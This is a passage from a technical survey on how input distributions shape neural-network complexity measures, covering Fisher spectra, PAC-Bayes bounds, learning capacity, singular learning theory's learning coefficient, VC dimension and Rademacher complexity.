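*Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) also found this even spread in the Fisher eigenvalues of a network with about 270,000 parameters. The inputs may not be its only cause. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) points out that in a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by matrices, adding layers drives the large and small eigenvalues of the matrices' product exponentially far apart, whatever the data.

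### Synthetic inputs

Yang and colleagues varied the inputs while keeping the architecture fixed. They generated normally distributed inputs with 200 coordinates, where coordinate i had variance b·exp(−c·i). A randomly initialized teacher network assigned each input to one of ten classes. Student networks then trained on 50,000 of these inputs until they fitted every label.

With c = 0.001, the inputs varied almost equally in all directions, and the students' Fisher and Hessian spectra were flat beyond about the first hundred eigenvalues. With c = 0.1, the spectra kept falling, by about three orders of magnitude over the 500 eigenvalues measured. The students also made far fewer errors on new inputs when the input spectrum was steep. For a teacher with 20 hidden units, a student with 10 hidden units at c = 0.5 did about as well as a student with 500 hidden units at c = 0.1.

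These experiments are good evidence that the input spectrum shapes the Fisher spectrum, since nothing else in the design would flatten it. They are weaker evidence about why the students generalize, because a steep input spectrum also makes the task easier. At c = 0.5, five directions carry 90% of the input variance, so the labels depend mostly on five numbers, while at c = 0.001 it takes 178 directions to reach 90%. The ratio b/c was also fixed to keep the total variance about constant, but with only 200 coordinates the total is 9 at c = 0.001 and 48 at c = 0.1.

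The labels matter too. When Yang and colleagues randomized some of the MNIST labels but kept the images the same, the Fisher spectrum became flatter and its largest eigenvalues grew.

### A guarantee based on the spectrum

Yang and colleagues used the Hessian spectrum to prove a limit on a network's error on new data. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution Q around the trained weights. With n training examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

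error on new data ≤ training error + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

P is a prior distribution that does not depend on the training examples, and KL(Q, P) measures how far Q departs from it. A wide Q stays close to the prior but includes networks that fit badly. Suppose P is normal with variance 1/ε in every direction. For a simplified version of the bound, the best normal Q has variance

1/(2(n − 1)λ_i + ε)

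along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. Dividing by the prior variance gives α/(λ_i + α) with α = ε/(2(n − 1)), exactly as in Bayesian linear regression. Q is narrow along stiff directions and almost as wide as the prior along sloppy ones, which therefore add little to KL(Q, P). Yang and colleagues define the effective dimension as the number of eigenvalues at or above this α, a sharp version of the smooth sum.

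A network with two hidden layers of 600 units was trained on n = 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Of its roughly 0.8 million parameter directions, 2,429 counted as stiff. The simplified bound is a sum of three terms divided by 4(n − 1), or about 220,000. The largest term, 8,526, comes from the distance the weights moved during training. The stiff directions contribute 6,810, and all the others together contribute only 5,090. If the eigenvalues were all equally large, the sum would be on the order of the number of parameters and the bound would exceed 1, making it useless.

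For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the full bound on the error was 0.32, while the actual error was about 0.089 and guessing would give about 0.5. Dziugaite and Roy had reached 0.161 in 2017 by numerically optimizing a bound of this kind, but Yang and colleagues' formula shows explicitly how the bound depends on the spectrum. However, the formula uses the trained network's spectrum, so the bound can't be computed from the inputs alone.

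### Paths of many networks

The effective dimension describes one trained network. A related question is how much the predictions of different networks vary as they learn. Mao and colleagues summarize experiments from 2024 in which the team trained networks with 0.6 million to 50 million weights on CIFAR-10, using different architectures, optimizers and forms of regularization. They recorded each network's predicted probabilities for every image at many stages of training. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, each set of predictions is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space.

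They then measured the distance between every pair of points and looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved these distances. Two dimensions captured 71% of the distance structure, and 50 captured 98%. Linear classifiers trained directly on the pixels could not fit the data perfectly, but they followed similar paths, and a map built from the linear models alone also represented the deep networks well.

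Mao and colleagues attribute the low dimension of these paths to the task and not to the networks' limited flexibility, since deep networks can fit even random data. As evidence that real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, they computed input correlation spectra for CIFAR-10 pixels, one-second spectrograms of bird sounds, and stretches of Wikipedia text. In all three, the eigenvalues dropped sharply at first and then spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. For the text, they used the internal representations of BERT, a trained language model, so the text spectrum partly reflects what BERT had learned.

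### Three quantities that control the paths

Linear regression gives a simple example of how the input spectrum affects the paths. Mao and colleagues consider a linear model with more weights than training examples, trained by gradient descent with step size η. Here λ_i now denotes the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries x_i·x_j/n, which are the nonzero eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix. Each step multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_i. After T steps, the model has mostly fitted the directions with λ_i above 1/(ηT) and barely fitted the others, so stopping early acts like a threshold on the eigenvalues at about 1/(ηT). With λ_i = exp(−0.1(i − 1)), a step size near 1 and 1,000 steps, the model has fitted about 70 directions, and ten times as many steps would add 23.

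Three quantities determine how many dimensions the paths from many random starting points occupy:

- the slope c of the input spectrum;
- the ratio σ\*/σ_w of the typical size of the true weights to that of the initial weights;
- the number of steps T.

Each path combines a shared route from zero to the correct outputs with a random part that depends on the initial weights. The shared route bends because the model learns different directions at different speeds, but it needs few dimensions. For 50 examples and c = 0.2, the theory guarantees that the 21st eigenvalue of the shared route's spread is less than a thousandth of the largest. The calculated eigenvalues fell about twice as fast as the theory guarantees.

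The random part can need many more dimensions. A direction with a small λ_i starts with a small random error, of variance σ_w²·λ_i, but the error takes longer to disappear, about 1/(ηλ_i) steps. The two effects cancel, so every direction the model has had time to learn contributes about σ_w²/(2η), while directions it has not had time to learn contribute much less. Longer training and larger initial weights therefore raise the number of dimensions.

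A steeper spectrum means the model learns fewer directions in a given time, which shrinks the random part. It also makes the learning speeds differ more, which slows the decay in the common part, so steeper data do not always produce lower-dimensional paths. When the true weights were at least about nine times as large as the initial ones, Mao and colleagues found a broad region of slopes and training times in which fewer than three dimensions captured 95% of the variance.

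### How much of this comes from the inputs?

Experiments in Mao's thesis weaken the case that the inputs are the main cause of low dimensionality. The team trained 160 combinations of small networks and training settings on synthetic inputs with five classes. Ten dimensions captured about 99% of the structure of the distances with both flat and steep input spectra, though slightly less with steep ones. On CIFAR-10, paths towards random labels were also low-dimensional.

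Much of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Networks usually start by giving every class about the same probability and all end near the correct labels, so their paths have less room to differ. To test this, the team started networks from up to ten points where they made confident but arbitrary predictions. Three dimensions then captured more of the structure for steep input spectra than for flat ones, although with more dimensions the share captured was high for both.

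The argument against limited flexibility still holds, but the experiments give more support to an explanation that includes both the common starting point and the input spectrum than to one based on the input spectrum alone. The 50 dimensions describe differences between networks' predictions, so they don't imply that the data determine only 50 parameter directions in each network.

### Learning capacity

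Another way to measure complexity avoids the Hessian altogether. The more parameter directions a model must determine, the more its test loss falls as data accumulate. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, define the learning capacity as

C(N) = −N²·dU/dN,

where U(N) is the average test loss after training on N examples. The name comes from an analogy with heat capacity in physics, in which 1/N plays the part of temperature. If the data determine k directions well, the test loss is about k/(2N) above its minimum, so C = k/2. Each determined direction contributes one half.

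For a quadratic loss and a normal prior centred on the best weights, the learning capacity is half the sum of (λ_i/(λ_i + α))². In the geometric examples with α = 10⁻⁶, the learning capacity is 6.7 for c = 1 and 64 for c = 0.1, both slightly less than half the effective dimension. The input spectrum therefore affects both measures in almost the same way.

Chen and colleagues estimated the learning capacity of a real model by training 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, fitting a smooth curve to the test losses and taking its slope.

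| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| All-CNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 |

The values range from 0.04% to 1.9% of the number of weights, and they are still small when doubled to convert them into directions. The uncertainty for the two MNIST networks is almost as large as the estimates, so we can't tell from the table which of them has the larger capacity.

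The method also works for models without a fixed list of parameters, such as random forests. At small sample sizes, different architectures trained on the same dataset had the same learning capacity, which suggests that the data, not the architecture, set the limit there. However, the measure doesn't identify which directions the data determine, and it reflects everything that affects the test loss, including the labels and the training procedure.

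### The count changes with the inputs used for prediction

All these measures assume that the inputs used for prediction resemble the training inputs. Methods such as least squares and ridge regression allow a measure without this assumption, because their prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the n observed outcomes. If the weights are s_1(x), …, s_n(x), noise of variance σ² in the outcomes causes noise of variance σ²·Σs_j(x)² in the prediction. For least squares with p independent features and more than p observations, the average of Σs_j(x)² over the training inputs is exactly p/n, so n times this average is the number of parameters. The same calculation on other inputs gives an effective number of parameters for those inputs.

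The two numbers can differ greatly even when the new inputs come from the same distribution. The table shows the expected values for least squares with 100 observations of independent, normally distributed features with equal variance. When there are more features than observations, least squares uses the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

| Features | Count at training inputs | Count at new inputs |
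|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

When there are about as many features as observations, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, while new inputs vary equally in all of them. The weights along these directions are very uncertain, which makes predictions at new inputs unstable. With 1,000 features, small weights are enough to fit the 100 training outcomes perfectly, so the noise in those outcomes has little effect on predictions at new inputs. This is how a model that fits its training data perfectly can use a different effective number of parameters on unseen inputs, as Curth and colleagues found. But a low effective number doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the fit with 1,000 features recovers on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true weight vector.

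If the new inputs come from a different distribution, let μ_i be their mean square along the i-th eigenvector of the training inputs. For ridge regression with threshold α, the count becomes

Σ μ_i·λ_i / (λ_i + α)².

In the geometric examples with α = 10⁻⁶, the count on inputs like the training data is about 13 for c = 1 and 129 for c = 0.1. On inputs with μ_i = 1 in every direction, it rises to about one million for c = 1 and ten million for c = 0.1. Most of the increase comes from directions with λ_i close to α. The data determine the weights better in directions with much larger λ_i, and the ridge penalty keeps the weights near zero in directions with much smaller λ_i.

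The thin cloud around the line x1 = x2 has eigenvalues 2 and 0.0002. With ordinary least squares, the count is 2 on inputs from the cloud but 10,001 on inputs that vary as much across the line as along it. A ridge penalty with α = 0.01 reduces the 10,001 to 4.8 by shrinking the estimate of w1 − w2 by 98%. This barely changes predictions within the cloud, but if the true weights are (3, 0), the average prediction on the input (1, −1) is 0.06 instead of 3.

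## Does the learning coefficient depend on the input distribution?

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings fit equally well. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. The loss is an average over the inputs, so λ can depend on the input distribution. Whether λ falls when the inputs cover a narrower range depends on the kind of model.

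### Excess loss and volume

The excess loss K(θ) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, over the inputs, between the true distribution of outputs and the model's predictions. For regression with normal noise of variance 1,

K(θ) = ½·E[(f_θ(x) − f\*(x))²],

where f\* is the true function and E is the average over the inputs. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings with K(θ) < ε, weighted by the prior. Watanabe proved that, for small ε,

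V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put it, λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Their local learning coefficient follows the same law but counts only the settings in a small ball around one minimum. For example, λ is 1 at the minimum of θ₁² + θ₂² but only ¼ at the minimum of θ₁²θ₂⁴, which is much flatter.

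A model is regular if no two parameter settings give the same predictions and the Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. A regular model with d parameters has learning coefficient λ = d/2, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that this value doesn't depend on the data distribution. But whether a model is regular depends partly on the inputs. The researcher Zach Furman agrees that neural networks are singular (not regular) for certain data distributions, rather than simply on their own. He adds that a model can also be singular in a sense that doesn't depend on the data, when parameter settings arbitrarily close to each other define the same function.

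*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats λ as a property of the model, the truth and the prior together. The truth includes the input distribution, because K averages over it. The prior has no effect on λ as long as it is positive and bounded near the solutions.

### A linear model and a single ReLU unit

In a linear model with true weights w\*,

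K(w) = ½·(w − w\*)ᵀΣ(w − w\*),

where Σ is the input correlation matrix. If the inputs span r dimensions, Σ has r positive eigenvalues s₁, …, s_r. The condition K < ε limits the error in w to √(2ε/s_i) along each of those r eigenvectors and leaves it free in all other directions. The volume is therefore proportional to

ε^(r/2) / √(s₁·s₂⋯s_r),

and λ = r/2. A model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500 if the inputs span the whole space, but λ = 5 if they lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. The sizes of the eigenvalues affect only the constant c.

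A bounded input range can also lower λ. An example is the model f(x) = a·ReLU(x − b) near a = 0 and b = 1.5, when the true function is zero.

- If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the kink is out of their reach and the output is zero whatever the value of a. K is zero throughout the neighbourhood, so V(ε) doesn't shrink and λ = 0.
- If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 3, then K = a²(3 − b)³/18, or about 0.19a². K < ε now requires |a| to be less than about 2.3√ε, while b remains free, so λ = ½.

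The value 0 comes from the definition rather than from Watanabe's theorem, which assumes that K is not zero throughout the region. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the theorem also assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities is analytic. ReLU networks do not satisfy this in general, although here K is a polynomial near the chosen point.

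With inputs between 0 and 3, λ is still ½ if the kink is at b = 2.9, close to the edge of the data. But K is then only about 0.00006a², so it would be hard to distinguish a = 1 from a = 0 even with 1,000 observations.

### What the coefficient predicts

In Bayesian learning, λ determines how strongly the data favour one region of parameter space over another. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data when its parameters come from that region. Around a minimum θ\* with training loss L_n(θ\*), it is

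F_n = n·L_n(θ\*) + λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n + a bounded term.

If two regions fit the training data equally well but their learning coefficients differ by Δ, the odds in favour of the region with the lower coefficient grow roughly in proportion to n^Δ, where n is the number of observations. With Δ = ½ and n = 10,000, n^Δ is 100.

Murfet and colleagues also give Watanabe's formula, by which the expected error of Bayesian predictions is about λ/n on new inputs from the same distribution. For the model with 1,000 weights and inputs in a ten-dimensional subspace, the expected error is about 5/n instead of 500/n. The formula does not cover inputs outside the subspace.

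These results describe what happens as the sample grows, but ordinary training uses a fixed dataset, as Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They use λ to rank solutions and treat when training moves from one solution to another as a separate question.

### Estimating the coefficient

Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few kinds of network. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) studies deep linear networks and three-layer ReLU networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds that match known values when the network has one input.

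For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained ones:

1. Start from the trained parameters θ\*.
2. Take many small steps. Each one follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards θ\*.
3. Average the loss over the parameters visited, subtract the loss at θ\* and multiply by nβ.

The steps approximately sample from a density proportional to

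exp(−nβ·L_n(θ) − (γ/2)·‖θ − θ\*‖²),

where γ sets the strength of the pull. The theory recommends β = 1/ln n, though researchers often choose other values because the sampling works better. Lau and colleagues checked the method against exact values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

The definition of λ requires the true distribution, which nobody knows. The estimator needs only data and trained parameters, but its justification assumes that these parameters are a local minimum of the expected loss. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) acknowledges that there is no clear way to check this assumption and that it is unlikely to hold during training. For transformers, the paper treats the order of the estimates as more reliable than their values.

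### Analytic models and narrow ranges

Suppose that the model is analytic in its inputs and parameters, that its inputs are bounded, and that it can represent the true function exactly. Then every input distribution whose support contains an open set gives the same λ. By the identity theorem, K is zero at the same parameter settings for all these distributions. That alone does not fix the rate at which V(ε) shrinks, which requires a further argument. For squared loss, it goes as follows:

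1. Near a solution θ\*, one can write f_θ(x) − f\*(x) as a finite sum of terms g_j(θ)·h_j(x, θ), where all the g_j are zero at θ\*. Use as few terms as possible.
2. Then K = ½·gᵀMg, where g is the list of the g_j and M is a matrix whose entries are the averages of h_i·h_j over the inputs.
3. At θ\*, the functions h_j are linearly independent in x, since otherwise fewer terms would be enough. By the identity theorem, they are also independent on any open set, so M is positive definite at θ\* and close to it.
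4. K therefore lies between two positive multiples of g₁² + g₂² + ⋯ near θ\*. Multiplying K by a constant changes c but not λ or m.

The functions g_j do not depend on the input distribution, so neither do λ and m. The last step uses a standard comparison lemma, found in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026). *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) defines the coefficient directly from a list of functions like the g_j.

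The cubic polynomial from the discussion of sloppy models has a learning coefficient of λ = 2 whether its inputs fill [−1, 1] or [−0.1, 0.1], but its smallest Fisher eigenvalue is about 700,000 times smaller on the narrow range than on the wide one.

The estimator does respond to this difference. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures s_i, the sampled parameters have variance 1/(nβs_i + γ) in each direction, and the estimate is

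½·Σ s_i/(s_i + α), with α = γ/(nβ).

This is half the effective dimension. The table shows the result for the cubic with γ = 1, using the expected loss in place of the training loss.

| nβ | Inputs in [−1, 1] | Inputs in [−0.1, 0.1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 2.00 | 1.98 |

For an analytic model, the estimate at a realistic sample size can be more informative about a narrow input range than the exact coefficient is. But the estimate depends on the scale chosen through β and γ, as well as on the model and the data.

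When the support contains no open set, λ can fall in analytic models too, as it does in the linear model above and with some finite sets of inputs. Cullen and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Each output is a quadratic form xᵀQx. With d inputs, p outputs and enough hidden units, their general formula gives λ = p·d(d + 1)/4, which is one half for each independent entry of the p matrices Q.

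This general formula holds only when the inputs determine every entry. Cullen and colleagues' experiments use addition modulo a prime p, where each input encodes two numbers by setting two of 2p coordinates to 1. For p = 5, the general formula gives λ = 137.5. But there are only 25 possible inputs with five outputs each, which can determine at most 125 combinations of entries, so λ at a typical solution is at most 62.5. They offer the general formula as a reference point for the architecture and derive separate formulas for this task.

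### Modes and the effective distribution

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) study which patterns in text can affect an estimate of the learning coefficient. They put the probability of each continuation given each context into a matrix, then use singular value decomposition to split the matrix into modes. Each mode links a weighted group of contexts to a weighted group of continuations. For example, one mode in the Pile, a large collection of text, links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to".

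The strength of a mode depends on how often its contexts occur. If two words occur only as a pair, the mode's strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability one in a million gives a mode of strength 0.001. Dropping all modes below a cutoff gives what Chen and Murfet call the effective true distribution. It keeps the frequencies of the contexts but simplifies the distribution of what follows them.

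They prove that, under certain conditions, estimates for the full and the simplified distributions are close. With a constant step size and a large enough sample, the difference is at most about

nβ·Q·A/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B.

A and B limit how much the dropped modes affect the gradient of the loss and the loss itself. Q limits the size of the gradient, and M limits how fast it changes. In experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, nβ was 10 and γ was 300. With these values, Q = 10 and M = 20 give a bound of 10A + 20B. Chen and Murfet offer plausibility arguments, but no measurements, for the assumption that A and B are small.

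The theorem also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 for these settings. In a quadratic landscape, M is at least the largest curvature, and a direction with curvature 30 contributes half its full value to the estimate. The theorem would therefore apply only when every direction contributes less than half its full value. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a maximum curvature of 150 for a trained image network with 270,000 parameters. They suggest relaxing the condition by using a smaller nβ and a larger γ.

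Raising the inverse temperature β lets rarer patterns contribute to the estimate of the learning coefficient, and lowering it restricts the estimate to coarser patterns. This may also explain why estimates look stable when the trained parameters are not at a minimum of the true loss, because the parameters may be close to a minimum of the loss for the patterns the model has learned.

### Is the small-error limit the right scale?

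The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the limit ε → 0 says little about real networks. His example in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* is a tanh network with one input and 128 hidden units,

f(x) = Σ a_i·tanh(b_i·x),

with normally distributed inputs and a true function of zero. He splits the network's output into Hermite modes, which are polynomials that are orthogonal under the normal distribution. The higher modes are so weak that they have no noticeable effect until the sample is enormous. In his sampling experiment, the estimate of λ kept growing, roughly as the square of ln n, instead of settling at a fixed value.

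Vaintrob gives the limit as λ = 64, because setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero makes the output zero. This is only an upper bound, and small incoming weights give a much lower one. In the power series for the output, the coefficient of x^(2k+1) is proportional to Σ a_i·b_i^(2k+1). If no b_i exceeds s = ε^(1/(4J+2)) in size, the terms from k = J onwards are at most of order √ε, which leaves only J conditions on the weights. Multiplying the volume of these small b_i by the fraction of outgoing weights that meet the J conditions gives

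λ ≤ (128 + J + J²)/(4J + 2).

For J = 11 the bound is about 5.7, less than a tenth of 64.

The criticism of the scale still applies after this correction. With J = 11, s is ε^(1/46), so the limit on the incoming weights falls to one half only when the excess loss ε is about 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 10¹⁴ observations to detect.

In another essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob adds that almost any small change to the loss removes exact singularities. For the two-weight predictor, moving the inputs from the line into the thin cloud raises λ from ½ to 1, although 100 observations determine w1 − w2 hardly any better than before. His own example is approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of smaller ones. The singular values of trained weight matrices tend to fall gradually with their index i, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5), and he reports that treating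 the small ones as zero gives wrong predictions for the free energy.

Vaintrob considers the estimator a useful measure of how many directions matter at a given scale, whether or not a singularity is the cause. The table for the cubic supports this view for a narrow range of inputs, since only the estimates at finite nβ differ between the ranges.

### Does a lower coefficient mean a simpler function?

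AI safety researcher Joar Skalse makes a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The theory implies that Bayesian learning eventually favours solutions with low λ, but it doesn't show that these solutions are simple functions or that they generalize well from little data. Both properties depend on the parameter-to-function map.

Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of x^k is a product of k + 1 parameters. The only data point is (1, 1). The constant function 1 and x⁴ have the same λ, although Skalse argues that x⁴ has a lower one and that the constant is the most natural fit. On the single point, the loss depends only on the sum of the coefficients, and the constant term is itself a parameter, so λ = ½ at every solution. If the inputs cover an interval, each of the five coefficients contributes ½, whether or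 not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the class. Only the multiplicity differs, and it slightly favours the constant.

His general point is still correct, as a one-parameter model shows. Let f(x) = (1 + u³)·x². At u = 0 the function is x², and K is proportional to u⁶ near that point, so λ = 1/6. At u = −1 the function is zero, and K is roughly proportional to (u + 1)² near that point, so λ = 1/2. The coefficient is therefore lower for x² than for the zero function, even though most people would call the zero function simpler.

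In the discussion below the essay, Daniel Murfet, a co-author of several of the papers above, largely agreed. He separated the question of how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks do so on natural data. In his view, the theory nearly answers the first, apart from some open technical points. It reduces the second to why λ and a few related quantities are low for such networks and data, which it has not yet explained. He also noted that λ measures how much it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a given model, not the complexity of a function in isolation.

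Liam Carroll, who has written an introduction to the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed this was likely for neural networks but said it required assumptions from outside the theory. Vaintrob argued that complexity relative to the loss landscape is a meaningful concept and has led to some confirmed predictions. He also thought then that realistic samples were large enough to reveal approximate singularities, a more favourable view than he took in his later essays.

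### One network, different data

Wang and colleagues measured the same trained network on different inputs. Their data-refined coefficient replaces the training distribution with another, and their weight-refined coefficient varies only one component of the network while the other weights stay fixed. They applied both to a two-layer transformer they had trained on part of the Pile, with eight attention heads in each layer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text.

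Some heads in the second layer had learned particular word combinations, while two induction heads had learned to continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. On computer code from GitHub, the estimated learning coefficients were much lower for the word-combination heads than for the induction heads. Code often repeats syntax and variable names but contains fewer of the word combinations found in ordinary prose.

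The two induction heads had nearly identical learning coefficient estimates on the training distribution. On code, one had a clearly higher estimate, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn and looked at the predictions that worsened most. These involved punctuation and other syntax more often for the head with the higher estimate.

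It is less clear whether these differences reflect changes in λ itself. If a model fits the truth exactly, changing how often inputs occur cannot change λ as long as the support stays the same and no frequency changes by more than a fixed factor C. K then also changes by at most a factor of C, which affects the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. This holds for ReLU networks as well as analytic ones. Real transformers do not fit the truth exactly, so their coefficients could change, but the estimates may also differ because the sampling works at a finite scale.

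### Changing the training data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used such measurements to choose training data. They measured how the average excess loss around a solution would change if a particular example became slightly more frequent. For small changes the response is linear, so one can invert it to find changes to the data that should produce a desired change in the model.

They tried this on a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which transformers classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data contained no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit every training example:

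- **Nested** accepts a sequence only if the parentheses are properly nested.
- **Equal-Count** accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses.

Networks that follow these rules agree on the support but give opposite answers on the excluded sequences. The right answer on those sequences is always to reject, so accuracy is near 1 for networks that follow Nested and near 0 for networks that follow Equal-Count.

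Wang and Murfet measured responses in 30 trained networks and looked for examples that affected the two solutions differently. They found two types and generated more of each. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without the two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and along most of their length more parentheses have closed than opened. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them gives no evidence about which rule is right.

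The team then estimated λ for 15 networks on the original data and on each enriched dataset. As predicted, the almost-nested examples raised the estimate for Nested networks and hardly changed it for Equal-Count networks. The almost-equal examples were predicted to raise the estimate for Equal-Count networks, but they lowered it for all networks, most of all for Nested ones. The gap still shifted in favour of Nested, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

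Finally, they trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten random initializations and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost-nested examples | 0.004 |
| With almost-equal examples | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested examples, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost-equal examples moved more networks towards Nested, but many still learned Equal-Count.

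The results are good evidence that changing how often training examples appear can influence how a network behaves off-support, even when the examples fit both rules. They are weaker evidence that differences in the exact λ are the cause. Almost-nested sequences already occurred in the original data, and both solutions fit the labels almost perfectly, so the exact coefficients may hardly have changed. The explanation also relies on Wang and Murfet's hypothesis that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that Bayesian learning favours. Their results support this hypothesis but do not prove it.

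## Does a smaller or lower-dimensional support reduce a model's capacity to fit data?

Restricting the support lowers some measures of a model's capacity, but large neural networks usually still have enough capacity to fit any labels. Capacity is how rich a set of labelings or functions the model class can produce across all parameter settings, whereas ranks, spectra and learning coefficients describe a model near one setting. Worst-case measures of capacity allow any inputs, including ones that never occur, while data-dependent measures use only inputs from the distribution.

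### VC dimension on a restricted support

A linear classifier answers yes when w·x + b is positive. For inputs with d coordinates, the VC dimension of linear classifiers, the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way, is d + 1:

1. Take d + 1 points that do not all lie in one hyperplane, such as the corners of a triangle in the plane. Some choice of w and b gives w·x + b any desired values at these points, so every labeling is possible.
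2. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions around them) overlap. No hyperplane can separate the two groups, so at least one labeling is impossible.

If all inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace, a linear classifier's score w·x + b depends only on the k coordinates within that subspace, so the classifier's VC dimension falls to k + 1. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but 67 of them are always black, which lowers the VC dimension from 785 to at most 718.

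A lower-dimensional support does not necessarily reduce a model's capacity if the support is curved. The points (t, t², …, t^d) form a one-dimensional curve, but on this curve w·x + b can be any polynomial in t of degree at most d. Such a polynomial can change sign up to d times, so linear classifiers can label any d + 1 distinct points on the curve in every possible way. A linear classifier's capacity depends on the dimension of the smallest flat set that contains the support, rather than the dimension of the support itself.

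A ReLU network can fit any labels on distinct inputs even when those inputs all lie on a straight line. With one input and H hidden units, it can pass through any H + 1 points by placing a kink at each of the first H points and choosing the slopes from left to right so that the line reaches each next point. With more input coordinates, the network can first project the inputs onto a direction that gives them all different values. So n − 1 hidden units can fit any labels on n distinct inputs, wherever those inputs lie.

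A finite support does limit a model's capacity. A questionnaire with ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible answer sheets, so no model that uses only the answers can have a VC dimension above 1,024. With 50,000 respondents and random labels, many identical sheets would have different labels, and no model could fit them all, however many parameters it had.

*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a related result for classes separated by a smooth boundary on a manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue). If the data can be distributed over the manifold in any way, the VC dimension can be infinite. If the data's density has an upper bound, the number of samples needed depends on the manifold's dimension and shape but not on the number of input coordinates. Restricting the support alone is therefore not always enough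 to limit the number of samples needed.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels on inputs from the distribution. For n inputs,

R_n = E[ max_f (1/n)·Σ σ_i·f(x_i) ],

where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E averages over the labels and the inputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match every labeling has R_n = 1. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

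expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R_n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R_n is now the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ at most B, the calculation is short:

1. The sum is w·Σσ_i·x_i / n. The best w points in the direction of Σσ_i·x_i, which gives (B/n)·‖Σσ_i·x_i‖.
2. The average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length.
3. In the average of ‖Σσ_i·x_i‖², the terms σ_iσ_j·x_i·x_j with i ≠ j cancel, because the labels are independent. Only Σ‖x_i‖² remains.

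The result is

R_n ≤ B·√(E‖x‖²/n).

With B = 10, inputs of length 1 and 10,000 observations, the bound is 0.1, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or a million. Confining the inputs to fewer dimensions without shortening them also has little effect on the exact value. For inputs of length 1, the exact value is B/√n if they are all at right angles to one another and about 0.80·B/√n if they all lie on one line.

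### Covering numbers

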